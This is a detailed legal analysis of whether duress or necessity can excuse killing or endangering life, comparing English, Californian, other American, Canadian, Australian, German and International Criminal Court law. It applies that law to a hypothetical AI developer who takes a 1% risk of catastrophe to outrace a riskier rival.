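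Lord Jauncey gave the main speech for the majority. Hale and Blackstone had not included attempted murder among the crimes that duress could not excuse, but he did not think this settled the question, because an attempt was only a minor offence in their time. That left him free to decide the point as a matter of policy, and he argued mainly that an attempted murderer must have intended to kill, whereas a murderer need not have.

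Jauncey asked what would happen if two men inflicted nearly identical stab wounds under duress. The first means to kill, but his victim reaches a surgeon in time and survives. The second means only to injure, but nobody finds his victim in time, and the victim dies. If duress were a defence to attempted murder but not to murder, the first man would go free and the second would get a life sentence. Jauncey could see no justification for that, saying it was "pure chance" that an attempted murderer was not a murderer.

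He gave a similar example about two bombs. The first bomber plants a bomb in a passenger aircraft, intending it to explode in flight, but it goes off on the ground and injures some 200 people, many of them permanently. The second intends a bomb to go off on the ground and disable the pilot of a light aircraft, but it explodes in the air and kills him. Jauncey thought it would offend common sense if only the second bomber went to prison.

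These examples make a strong case for treating murder and attempted murder alike, but that could equally mean allowing duress as a defence to both. Jauncey's argument for barring it therefore depends on the bar for murder being right, which he based on the sanctity of human life. He would have preferred English law never to have made duress a full defence to any crime.

Lord Lowry, dissenting, thought that only "the stark fact of death" could explain where the law drew the line. Murder was set apart by its result rather than by the wickedness of the intention, since a man who meant only to injure could be guilty of it. Extending the bar to attempts would add little deterrence, because anyone who set out to kill under threat would already be guilty of murder if he succeeded. It might also take away, after the event, a defence that Gotts had when he attacked his mother. Lowry thought that Parliament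 should make such a change.

Lord Keith agreed with him, and doubted that a person acting under duress has a truly evil intention. A man whose family is under threat may drive a car bomb into a checkpoint to kill the people there, but he will probably be as relieved as anyone if the bomb fails to go off.

Lowry seems to have had the better argument about the earlier law, since English writers had usually named only murder and treason as exceptions. Jauncey's comparison is harder to answer on grounds of fairness. Even the majority were uneasy, and Lord Templeman and Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who voted with Jauncey, wanted Parliament to settle the matter.

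*Gotts* removed one anomaly and left others nearby. The position is now as follows:

| Charge | Intention required | Must someone die? | Is duress available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | To kill or cause really serious injury | Yes | No |
| Attempted murder | To kill | No | No |
| Wounding with intent | To cause really serious injury | No | Yes |
| Conspiracy to murder | That someone be killed, under an agreement | No | Yes |

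Duress is a defence to wounding with intent but not to murder, so a defendant can oddly lose the defence after he has finished acting. If he stabs someone under threat, meaning to cause serious injury, he can plead duress unless the victim dies of the wound and the charge becomes murder. Lord Griffiths admitted in *Howe* that this might not be logical, but attributed it to the law's special regard for human life.

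Gotts was charged with both attempted murder and wounding with intent for the same attack. He could have pleaded duress to the wounding charge but not to the attempted murder charge. The jury would then have had to decide whether a frightened teenager had meant to kill his mother or only to injure her badly, because duress could excuse him only if he had not meant to kill her.

Milgate had warned about conspiracy before the House decided *Gotts*. Suppose a man under threat of death agrees to plant a bomb in a crowded supermarket and does so, but someone finds and defuses it. Whether he can plead duress then depends on whether the prosecutor chooses to charge conspiracy or attempted murder.

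*Gotts* does establish that the bar can apply when nobody has died, provided that the defendant tried to kill. The developer therefore cannot escape the bar merely because everyone is still alive. But the majority relied on intention, which they thought was worse in an attempted murderer than in many murderers. The developer does not intend to kill or injure anyone, so *Gotts* gives a prosecutor no direct authority for applying the bar to her.

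According to the Law Reform Commission, Glanville Williams, a leading writer on English criminal law, proposed that duress should not excuse treason that endangers "hundreds or thousands of lives", because personal fears could not justify it. This limit would be much closer to the developer's case than anything in *Gotts*, since it concerns danger and does not require a death. However, it is a proposal about treason, and her plea does not rest on a purely personal fear, because she says that the rival would endanger even more people.

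### Hasan

The House of Lords returned to duress in *R v Hasan* (2005), a burglary case. Hasan had been a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, Sullivan, had a reputation for violence and had boasted of three recent murders. He also said that Sullivan ambushed him outside his home and threatened to harm him and his family unless he stole the contents of a safe. A man who said he had a gun drove him to the house and gave him a knife. The jury rejected his plea of duress, and he was sentenced to nine years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the Lords restored it, as e-lawresources' *R v Hasan* records.

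The decision made the defence much harder to use for people who associate with criminals. Under the rule summarised in the LCCSA's *R v Hasan (2005)* (2005), they lose it if they foresaw, or ought reasonably to have foreseen, a risk that someone would use threats of violence to compel them. This applies even if they did not foresee what crime they would have to commit. The rule further weakens reason 7, because a gang member would now usually lose the defence even if there were no bar.

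Lord Bingham nonetheless thought that the courts should lean "towards tightening rather than relaxing the conditions", because duress is a complete defence, the victim of the crime is usually innocent, and the prosecution has to disprove it. He also agreed with the Law Commission that the defence is especially difficult to investigate and disprove. He listed murder and attempted murder among the crimes to which duress is no defence. The threat must also be to the defendant, his immediate family or someone close to him. The developer could meet that requirement only because her rival's system endangers everybody.

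Parliament has still not taken up the judges' invitation in *Gotts*. The Law Commission is reviewing homicide again, and its *Reviewing the Law of Homicide* (2025) includes full and partial defences. But the Commission's first proposals, published in June 2026, concerned the offences, and Solicitor News' *Law Commission proposes biggest homicide law reform in generations* (2026) reported that the work on defences was still to come.

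## Find which law applies: where the bar is absolute, partial or absent

Criminal courts normally apply the law of their own state, whatever the nationality of the defendant or her victims. A developer who endangered everyone might in theory stand trial almost anywhere, but California and England are likely places because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is based in London. Both bar duress as a defence to murder, but California's bar covers more people because California defines murder more widely.

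Justice Kennard, writing separately in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Anderson* (2002), gave an example that helps in comparing these laws. Two armed robbers force their way into a car as it leaves a car park. One holds a gun to the driver's head and the other to his wife's head, and they order him to drive off at high speed without stopping for signs or lights. He obeys, and an innocent person dies in a crash. Like the developer, the driver wants nobody to die, and he takes a risk with other people's lives because refusing seems worse. (Unlike her, he is following somebody's orders, and he really has killed someone.)

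### England

In England the driver has a defence of duress, because he did not intend to kill or seriously injure anyone and the killing is therefore at most manslaughter. Duress is available for every crime except murder and attempted murder, according to *Homicide law* (2025), the Law Commission's call for evidence on reforming the law. The English bar is absolute but quite narrow. Its narrowness is easy to miss because the judges in *Howe* wrote about the value of innocent life in general, and the person who dies in the crash is as innocent as Elgar was.

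This design has the advantage of keeping the absolute rule for people who meant to do serious violence while letting the jury consider the pressure on everyone else. But the jury must still convict a father who kills a stranger to save his daughter, even if the jurors think they might have done the same.

The Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) recommended removing the bar. It proposed dividing murder into two degrees and making duress a full defence to both, and to attempted murder. The threat would have to be one of death or life-threatening harm, and the defendant would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that he met the requirements of the defence.

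The Law Commission later explained that the law should not stigmatise a killer who genuinely feared death or serious injury if an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done the same. It had first proposed a partial defence that would have reduced first-degree murder to second-degree murder, but dropped this because the killer would still have been a murderer. It also thought that duress had a stronger moral claim than provocation, which already reduced murder to manslaughter. Someone who kills under provocation is not trying to save anyone's life. *The Paradox of Disallowing Duress as a Defence to Murder* (Arenson, 2014) starts from the same comparison and describes the rule on provocation as a concession to human frailty.

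Respondents to the 2006 review disagreed about duress more than about any other subject, although they generally agreed that it should be some kind of defence. Rogers argued that anyone who intends death decides that one innocent person's life is worth more than another's, which the killer has no right to decide. He preferred a conviction for second-degree murder, with the judge free to choose a sentence other than prison, and called the full defence "politically unthinkable". Wilson suggested a separate offence that would avoid the murder label and the mandatory life sentence but still record the killer's responsibility for the death.

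Rogers's objection is close to Lord Mackay's in *Howe*, and the same reply applies, that excusing a killing does not mean recognising a right to kill. Wilson's suggestion seems more promising because it takes account of the death and the pressure together.

Ashworth objected to placing the burden of proof on the defendant. The Commission had defended this on the grounds that duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove, that the crimes are very serious, and that the European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to protect life. Ashworth replied that an honest defendant may find duress just as hard to prove, especially when it is one person's word against another's.

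This would be a serious problem for the developer, because she would have to prove what her rival was about to do, and most of the evidence would be in the rival's offices. At present the prosecution would have to disprove her defence. So the 2006 scheme would have given her a defence to murder, a crime for which she lacks the intention. That defence would have been harder to establish than the one she already has to manslaughter.

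The government put most of the Law Commission's recommendations on provocation and diminished responsibility into law in 2009 and, according to the Commission, rejected the rest. The Commission reopened the question of duress in August 2025 with a call for evidence that asked about the defence's "possible application to homicide offences". It also asked whether to consider necessity, which it had left out in 2006, but only so far as it raises problems specific to homicide.

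The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* schedules a consultation paper on defences for summer 2027 and a final report for 2028. The June 2026 proposals on the offences include a form of reckless manslaughter, which Rozenberg's *Murder, she wrote* describes as unreasonably taking a known risk of death or serious injury. If Parliament adopted that offence and left the bar on duress unchanged, duress would presumably still be a defence to it.

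### California

The driver is in a worse legal position in California, where murder includes some unintended killings. A person who drives very recklessly and kills someone can be guilty of second-degree murder through "implied malice", meaning that he consciously disregarded the danger to human life.

In the leading case, Robert Anderson and others at a camp near Eureka suspected Margaret Armstrong of molesting two girls. They beat her, tied her naked to a bush and left her. Anderson and Ron Kiern, the father of one of the girls, later saw her walking down the road, forced her into Kiern's car and eventually put her in the boot. Anderson testified that he had wanted to take her to hospital. He said he handed Kiern a rock the size of a cantaloupe only because Kiern threatened to beat him. The jury convicted Anderson of kidnapping and first-degree murder.

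California's Penal Code allows duress as a defence "unless the crime be punishable with death". Anderson argued that this now excluded only the few murders that can carry the death penalty, which his could not. The California Supreme Court rejected his argument by six to one. The wording came from an 1850 statute, when every murder was punishable with death, and the majority held that it had covered all murder ever since. The majority did not believe the legislature wanted the law of duress to change whenever the law on executions did. On Anderson's reading, a man with an earlier murder conviction who intentionally killed under duress would have committed no crime if he had not planned the killing, but a capital crime if he had.

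Like Stephen and the judges in *Howe*, the majority worried that gangs would exploit the defence. That worry is fair, although Kennard pointed out that people who join a gang usually lose the defence anyway. The majority also claimed that a person can always choose to resist, and that death will rarely be inevitable if he does. This is less convincing, since a defendant who had a reasonable chance to resist or escape would normally fail to prove duress even without the bar.

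Kennard would have barred duress only for capital murder. She thought it odd to demand that someone die rather than commit a crime for which the state would not execute him. She also noted that the majority treated every murder as a choice to take an innocent life. The forced driver makes no such choice, and she doubted that the legislature had meant to deny him the defence.

The majority answered that the situation was "not so grim". The driver could not plead duress to murder, but the threats would be highly relevant to whether he had consciously disregarded human life. If the jury decided that he had not, he would not be guilty of murder. He might still be charged with manslaughter, but California has never punished manslaughter with death, so duress appears to be a defence to it. Partly for this reason, the majority refused to treat killing under duress as manslaughter, since a killer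 could then use duress once to reduce the charge and again to escape it altogether.

This reply could help the developer a good deal. She could not plead her rival's 3% as a defence to murder, but she could offer it as evidence that she acted out of concern for human life. Her lawyers would have to be careful about how much they relied on the reply, because Anderson's case did not involve a reckless killing and the court did not need to decide the point.

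### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) does not bar duress or necessity as a defence to killing. The Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for American legislatures. Its director later counted thirty-four state codes that the model had influenced at least in part.

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code makes duress a defence to any offence. The defendant must have given in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". This would cover the forced driver and a man who shot a stranger because the robbers told him to. The textbook chapter *§ 23.08. Model Penal Code* quotes the official commentary's reason, that it is "hypocritical" to impose a standard which judges would not claim they could meet themselves. Coleridge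 had openly said that judges often had to impose such standards. The commentary is more convincing if the purpose of punishment is to blame people, but Coleridge's view is at least possible if the purpose is to set an ideal.

Several states have followed the Code on this. The New York State Senate's *§ 40.00 Duress* allows the defence in "any prosecution for an offense". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* defends a similar rule on the ground that the law should not condemn what most people would do in the same circumstances. Kennard's opinion in *Anderson* also lists Connecticut, North Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and Utah as allowing duress as a defence to homicide.

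None of this helps the developer much, because her rival has not threatened her with unlawful force to make her build anything. She would have to rely on section 3.02, the Code's version of necessity, which lawyers call the choice of evils. It justifies conduct that the defendant believes is necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law she breaks is meant to prevent. *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that a judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. This partly answers Coleridge's worry about people judging their own necessity.

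Section 3.02 also has a limit that matters especially for crimes of risk. Someone who recklessly created the emergency, or was reckless in judging that the act was necessary, cannot plead the choice of evils to a crime for which recklessness is enough, such as manslaughter. Suppose a captain recklessly runs his ship onto a reef, then seals a flooding compartment with one sailor inside to save ten others. He cannot use the plea against a manslaughter charge, but he can use it against a charge of murder for knowingly killing the sailor, because it is still open for crimes that require knowledge or purpose.

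Any charge against the developer would probably be for recklessness. If she was reckless in joining the race, or in arriving at the figure of 3%, section 3.02 would not give her a defence. The Code is therefore more generous than English law to people who kill on purpose, and can be stricter with people who only take risks. This makes some sense, because a person who risks other people's lives on a careless estimate has committed the fault that the law of recklessness exists to punish.

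The developer would also have trouble finding a state that has adopted section 3.02. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have never enacted any form of the defence, and that the other states have added significant restrictions. He called the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". *Necessity and Duress*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter used in Alaska, reports that every American jurisdiction recognises necessity in some form, about half of them by statute. On either count, many states rely on judge-made law, and Cohan reported that necessity does not cover intentional homicide under that law.

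Even where a statute exists, it may be narrower than the Model Penal Code. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils*, for example, requires the harm to be "imminent", a word that section 3.02 of the Code does not contain. Alaska allows duress for any offence, but allows necessity only as far as the common law permits. In a 2011 Alaskan decision reprinted by LibreTexts, a drunk man left a warm bar in Juneau to wait for his wife in their minivan, started the engine for heat, and fell asleep in the driver's seat. The appeal court refused him the necessity defence to a charge of drunk driving, partly because he had created his own need for heat. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against someone who pleaded necessity after choosing to start an AI company.

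### Kentucky, Washington and Arizona

Other American states keep a bar but word it differently, and small changes in wording make a large difference to the driver.

Kentucky's duress statute excludes only intentional homicide, so the driver can use the defence even if the prosecutor charges him with murder based on extreme recklessness. This wording is strong because it targets the fault that most troubled the English judges. Coleridge wrote about deliberate killing, and Lord Jauncey relied on the attempted murderer's intention to kill. Kentucky's choice-of-evils statute has the same exception, so the developer could at least ask a court there to hear her plea.

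Washington excludes murder and manslaughter from the defence of duress. A driver who recklessly kills someone has committed at least manslaughter, so he cannot use the defence. The argument for this rule is that an innocent person has died, whatever the driver intended. It also spares the jury an argument about what a frightened man was thinking. But the rule seems very harsh, because the driver may have reasonably thought he would get through the lights without hitting anyone.

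Arizona goes further and excludes offences involving homicide or serious physical injury. This removes the English anomaly about wounding, because a man who stabs someone under threat has no defence whether or not the victim dies. But the driver also has no defence if he breaks a pedestrian's back without killing him. Arizona's necessity statute has the same exclusion, so the developer could not avoid it by pleading necessity instead.

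### Canada and Australia

Section 17 of Canada's Criminal Code denies the defence of duress to anyone who commits murder, attempted murder or any of a long list of other crimes, including robbery and arson. Manslaughter is not on the list. The section may therefore excuse someone who kills a pedestrian when forced to drive recklessly, but not someone forced to rob a bank. The list is hard to explain by any principle and looks more like a record of the crimes that worried legislators at various times.

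The section covers only the person who commits the crime, so people who help him rely on the common law. The Ontario Court of Appeal held in *R v Aravena* (2015) that a helper can plead duress to murder, although it upheld the convictions in that case, which concerned the killing of eight members and associates of a motorcycle gang. The House of Lords drew much the same distinction in *Lynch* and abandoned it in *Howe*, and Lord Griffiths's doubts about it apply in Ontario too.

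Canadian courts treat necessity as an excuse for people who had no real choice. In *R v Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada required the disaster to be about to happen and virtually certain. The developer fails that test because, by her own figures, her rival's system has only a 3% chance of killing everyone if she stops.

Victoria, in Australia, has no bar, even for the person who does the killing. Its Crimes Act allows duress as a defence to murder if the threat is of death or really serious injury, much as the Law Commission proposed for England. The defendant must reasonably believe that obeying is the only reasonable way to avoid the harm, and what he does must be a reasonable response. Victoria's similar defence for sudden or extraordinary emergencies also covers murder. Australia's federal Criminal Code has both defences, with no exception for murder.

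This is probably the simplest way to do without a bar. The jury does not have to classify the killing before it hears about the pressure, and a man who shoots a stranger to avoid a beating will still lose because he responded unreasonably. The drawback is that much depends on what the jury thinks is reasonable. The developer might welcome that, since her rival's system is plausibly an extraordinary emergency and the defence does not require anyone to have threatened her.

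### Germany and the International Criminal Court

Kennard cited a survey that lists Belgium, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland among the European countries that allow duress as a defence to any crime. German law has two separate defences, one a justification and the other an excuse.

Section 34 of the German criminal code treats necessity as a justification when someone acts to avert a present danger, has no other way to avert it, and protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one she harms. The court has to consider how great the danger to each interest is. German lawyers generally hold that nobody may weigh one human life against another, so section 34 does not justify killing one innocent person to save several. The same principle lay behind a 2006 constitutional judgment about shooting down hijacked aircraft.

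Section 35 excuses a person who does wrong to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from a present danger to life, limb or liberty. It can apply to any offence, but not if he could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it. Dudley might well have been excused under it, although as captain he perhaps had a duty to accept more danger than his crew.

This arrangement answers Lord Mackay's objection, since a German court can acquit the killer and still hold that he acted wrongly. But it gives less protection to people who kill to save strangers. A man may have an excuse if he kills to protect his son, but not if he kills to protect a bus full of children he has never met.

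Section 34 is more interesting for the developer than section 35, because it makes the size of each danger part of the comparison. The rule against weighing lives does not obviously apply to someone who compares a 1% danger with a 3% danger to the same people. She could in principle rely on section 35 because she is one of those people, but it would excuse only her, not her engineers.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also does not bar duress as a defence to killing. The Yugoslavia tribunal had refused in *Erdemović* (1997) to accept duress as a complete defence to killing innocent people, but the states that agreed the treaty a year later did not adopt that rule. Article 31(1)(d) covers threats from other people and from circumstances beyond the defendant's control. The defendant or somebody else must face a threat of imminent death, or of continuing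 or imminent serious bodily harm. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

The court had to apply this to Dominic Ongwen, whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted as a boy in Uganda and who later became one of its commanders. In 2021 the judges convicted him of 61 crimes, including murder. They rejected his plea of duress on the evidence because they did not accept that he had been under the required kind of threat when he committed the crimes. The appeal judges upheld the convictions in 2022. This is only one case, but it suggests that a court can hear this plea from a man accused of mass atrocities without having to acquit him, which counts against the fear in *Howe* that terrorists would exploit the defence.

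The developer would easily meet the last condition in article 31(1)(d), because she intends no harm. The first would be harder to meet, because a 3% chance of disaster may not be a threat of imminent death. In any case, the court tries only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and none of these obviously describes what she has done.

The table shows how each of these laws would treat the forced driver, or anyone else who kills recklessly under pressure. It covers only duress.

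| Jurisdiction | Source of the rule | Offences barred | Effect on a reckless killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | *Howe* and *Gotts* | Murder and attempted murder | Defence open, because the offence is manslaughter |
| California | Penal Code, section 26, as the California Supreme Court reads it | All murder | No defence to murder, but threats may disprove implied malice |
| Model Penal Code | American Law Institute, section 2.09 | None | Defence open, unless the defendant recklessly exposed himself to the threat |
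| New York | New York State Senate, section 40.00 | None | Defence open, unless he intentionally or recklessly exposed himself to the threat |
| Kentucky | Duress statute | Intentional homicide | Defence open |
| Washington | Duress statute | Murder and manslaughter | No defence |
| Arizona | Duress statute | Offences involving homicide or serious physical injury | No defence |
| Canada | Criminal Code, section 17, and *Aravena* | Murder, attempted murder and many others, for the person who commits them | Defence open for manslaughter |
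| Victoria | Crimes Act | None, but murder requires a threat of death or really serious injury | Defence open |
| Australia (federal) | Criminal Code | None | Defence open |
| Germany | Criminal code, section 35 | None | Excuse open if the danger is to the defendant or someone close to him |
| International Criminal Court | Rome Statute, article 31(1)(d) | None | Defence open, but only for the crimes the court can try |

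Most of these bars would not apply to a developer whose system has not yet killed anyone, because they require a death or, for attempted murder, an intention to kill. Arizona might be different, because a prosecutor could argue that endangering people's lives is an offence "involving" homicide. But the more natural reading is that an offence in which nobody gets hurt involves neither homicide nor serious injury.

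## Name the offence: when running a risk of death counts as killing

The bar on duress and necessity applies only to particular offences, so the prosecutor has to name the developer's crime before the judge can decide whether the bar covers her. Criminal law grades killings mainly by the killer's state of mind. Intending to kill is the most serious, followed by knowing that someone will almost certainly die, being aware that someone might, and failing to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed. The number of people who might die has little effect on the grade, so running a 1% risk of killing everyone ranks fairly low.

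### Intention and virtual certainty

The developer does not want anyone to die, but a jury can sometimes find that a defendant intended a death he did not want. Suppose a man blows up an airliner in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be happy for the passengers to survive, but he knows they won't, and English law treats him as a murderer.

The House of Lords decided how sure such a person has to be in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find that Woollin intended serious injury if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Under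 the direction they approved, a jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and the defendant knew it.

The test was once much lower. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the majority disagreed on the test. One judge required her to have seen death or serious injury as highly probable, another required only that she saw it as probable, and a third would have convicted anyone who realised there was "a serious risk". Under the third test, the developer might have been guilty of murder if her system had killed someone. The Lords narrowed the test in 1985 and confirmed the change in *Woollin*.

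Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, accepted that the stricter test could spare a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because he may not foresee that death as virtually certain. Steyn thought a manslaughter conviction would deal with him adequately, since it can bring a life sentence. If this bomber is not a murderer, the developer clearly isn't one either. (Her position would be worse if the 1% struck each person separately, because some deaths would then be virtually certain.)

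The American Law Institute used almost the same standard in section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. A person causes a death "knowingly" only if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.

### Murder by extreme recklessness

Like California, many American states count some unintended killings as murder. The best-known example is *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a 1946 Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case. James Malone, who was 17, suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long as they sat at the lunch counter of a dairy store. Malone held a revolver against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the only bullet, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had not expected the gun to go off, because of where he had put the cartridge.

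The court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder and wrote that the consequences were "at least sixty per cent certain". The figure seems to come from his pulling the trigger three times on a gun with five chambers, which gives a 60% chance of firing the bullet if it was equally likely to be in any of them. But the court also stressed that the act was "uncalled-for". Malone had risked his friend's life for amusement, and he probably would not have gone free even if he had pulled the trigger only once, at a 20% risk.

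In *Commonwealth v. Ward* (1997), the defendant put two bullets into a five-chamber handgun, spun the cylinder, pointed the gun at his companion and pulled the trigger, with a 40% chance that it would fire. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reduced his conviction from first-degree to second-degree murder because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on premeditation, but refused to reduce it further to manslaughter.

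California has avoided putting a percentage on the risk of death. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two huge dogs with her husband in a San Francisco apartment building. A vet had warned her that the dogs were untrained and would be a liability in any household. The dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. In January 2001 one of them, Bane, who weighed about 150 pounds, killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway.

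A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge because he did not think she had known there was a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The Supreme Court of California rejected both tests and held that the defendant must know that her conduct endangers another person's life, "no more, and no less". A different judge later reinstated the murder conviction.

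The developer knows that she is endangering lives, since she has estimated the risk at 1%. Her lawyers would do better to argue about the act itself. Its natural consequences must be dangerous to life, and an older version of the test requires "a high degree of probability that it will result in death", which 1% is not in ordinary English. The court treated the two versions as a single standard in *Knoller*, and added in *People v. Reyes* (2023) that an act which is dangerous only in a vague or speculative sense is not enough.

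The prosecutor could reply that the courts have not always applied this strictly. In *People v. Watson* (1981), the same court let prosecutors charge a drunk driver with murder, although most drunk drivers, even very reckless ones, get home without killing anybody. He could also argue that the danger of an act depends on how much harm it may do, so 82 million expected deaths should count. But the revolver and dog cases each involved one victim, so they don't show whether a court may let a large number of people at risk make up for a small probability.

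The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* proposed a definition that would avoid this difficulty. A person's recklessness would show "extreme indifference" if she was aware of a substantial risk and her conduct was an extreme deviation from the standard of care. The definition does not require a high probability. Whether the developer was guilty would depend mostly on what a reasonable person would have done about the rival.

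### Manslaughter

If her system has killed some people but the courts survive, the most likely homicide charge against her in England is manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Law Commission's June 2026 proposals, summarised in *Homicide Offences*, would keep three kinds of unintended killing as manslaughter.

Reckless manslaughter fits her best. The prosecution would have to prove that her conduct caused a death, that she was aware of a risk that it would cause death or serious injury, and that taking the risk was unreasonable, "having regard to the circumstances as they knew or believed them to be". This definition is still only a proposal, from a consultation that closed on 30 September 2026, and lawyers disagree about whether reckless manslaughter is already a separate category. But English courts have defined recklessness in much the same way for other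 crimes since *R v G* (2003), and in *R v Lidar* (1999) the Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction based on recklessness.

The proposed definition refers to "a risk" and sets no minimum. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of recklessness in *R v Brady* (2006), where a man fell from a nightclub railing on to a woman on the dance floor below and badly injured her. His lawyers argued that recklessness required him to have foreseen an "obvious and significant" risk, but the court refused to add those words. A risk of 1%, or much less, is therefore large enough in England.

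The Model Penal Code requires the risk to be "substantial". In *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a fatal collision between skiers, the Colorado Supreme Court said that a risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely, because the size of the harm matters too. Its example was firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at another person's head. A judge who accepts that reasoning for a one-in-six chance of a single death would find it difficult to agree with a developer that a one-in-a-hundred chance of 8.2 billion deaths is insubstantial.

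Gross negligence manslaughter is for people who failed to attend to a danger. The Law Commission would leave it mostly as it is. The defendant must owe the victim a duty of care and negligently breach it when there is a serious, obvious and reasonably foreseeable risk of death. The breach must cause or significantly contribute to the death, and the conduct must be "truly exceptionally bad". The offence suits an engineer who skipped a safety test without thinking about why it was there. It suits the developer less well, because she thought carefully about the danger and decided to proceed. The prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to every person on Earth.

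The remaining category covers someone who causes death by committing another crime that is objectively dangerous. Running an AI company is not in itself a crime, but if the developer's work amounted to an endangerment offence, a resulting death might be manslaughter. Under the Law Commission's proposal, the other crime could not be a strict liability offence, for which the prosecution need not prove a guilty state of mind.

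### Why the developer's reasons count

In a trial for reckless manslaughter, the prosecutor has to prove that the developer's risk was unreasonable. The rival's 3% therefore bears on whether the developer committed the offence. She doesn't need a defence of necessity, so the bar on that defence doesn't apply.

American law reaches the same position in different words. Under the American Law Institute's section 2.02, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk that is substantial and "unjustifiable". Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act, given the defendant's purpose and what he knew. The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/4-6* is a shorter version of the same test. For negligence, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* leaves the jury to consider the degree of risk, the defendant's purpose, the circumstances known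 to him, and how far he fell below ordinary care.

The law treats a father very differently if he shoots a stranger dead because a gang will otherwise kill his three children. He intended to kill, and murder does not require that the killing be unreasonable. His reasons could lead to an acquittal only through a defence, which the bar rules out. An English jury would therefore weigh the developer's reasons for endangering 8.2 billion people, but could not treat the father's reasons for killing one person as grounds for acquittal.

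The law has a good reason for this, even though it looks perverse. Almost everything useful carries some risk of death. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 20% chance of killing the patient, and nobody calls her reckless if the patient would probably have died without it. If the law ignored the reasons for taking risks, it would have to ban surgery, driving and most building work. It can ban the deliberate killing of innocent people without banning any of these activities.

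A court would also judge the developer's reasons on more favourable terms than any defence offers. The prosecution would have to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and she would not have to show that the rival's disaster was about to happen or that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to the pressure. Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution would have to prove a gross departure from proper conduct, so a developer who weighed the risks slightly wrongly might be acquitted in an American court.

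The English proposal is more lenient about mistakes of fact. The Law Commission's wording refers to the circumstances as the defendant "knew or believed" them to be, while duress requires a reasonable belief. Suppose the rival's risk is 0.5%, but the developer honestly believes it is 3%. The jury would have to judge her decision as though it were 3%. This rule is worrying when applied to people in a race, who may easily believe that their competitors are careless. The jury could still decide that she never believed the 3% figure, or that the risk she took was unreasonable even if she did.

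Jurors might well take the second course. They don't have to compare expected deaths to decide what is "unreasonable", and some people will think that a private company has no right to run a 1% risk of killing everyone, whatever its rivals are doing. Their verdict would have much the same effect as the bar, except that they would have heard her reasons first and another jury could disagree.

California is a difficult case because its bar extends to murder by recklessness. If the prosecutor overcame the problem of the low probability of death, the developer could use the rival only as evidence about her state of mind, not as grounds for duress or necessity.

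### Before anyone has died

Every homicide offence requires a death, so the developer commits none if her system kills no one. If it kills everyone, no court will be left to try her. She could face a homicide charge only after a disaster that fell short of extinction, for example if the system killed ten thousand people before her engineers shut it down. Her company could then be charged separately with corporate manslaughter, which applies only to organisations.

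The prosecutor also cannot count the future generations who would never exist, although many philosophers think their loss would be the worst part of extinction. *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210* defines a human being as someone "who has been born and is alive", and English homicide law also protects only people who have been born.

Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, as the Lords stressed in *Gotts*, but not a death. English law has no offence of attempted manslaughter by recklessness, because an attempt means trying to bring something about. That leaves endangerment offences, which are complete once people are at risk. England has no general offence of recklessly endangering life, so a prosecutor would have to rely on laws that Parliament passed for other purposes.

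| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | How the defendant's reasons come in | Longest sentence for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance, England and Wales (2022 Act, section 78) | An act that creates a risk of serious harm to the public, with intention or recklessness | The risk must be unreasonable, and she can also prove a reasonable excuse | 10 years |
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 3 | An employer exposed people other than its employees to a risk | The employer can prove that it did everything reasonably practicable | 2 years |
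| Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | Reckless conduct that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury | The risk must be unjustifiable | 1 year |
| New York, first-degree reckless endangerment | Reckless conduct creating a grave risk of death, with depraved indifference to life | The risk must be unjustifiable, and good motives may disprove the indifference | 7 years |

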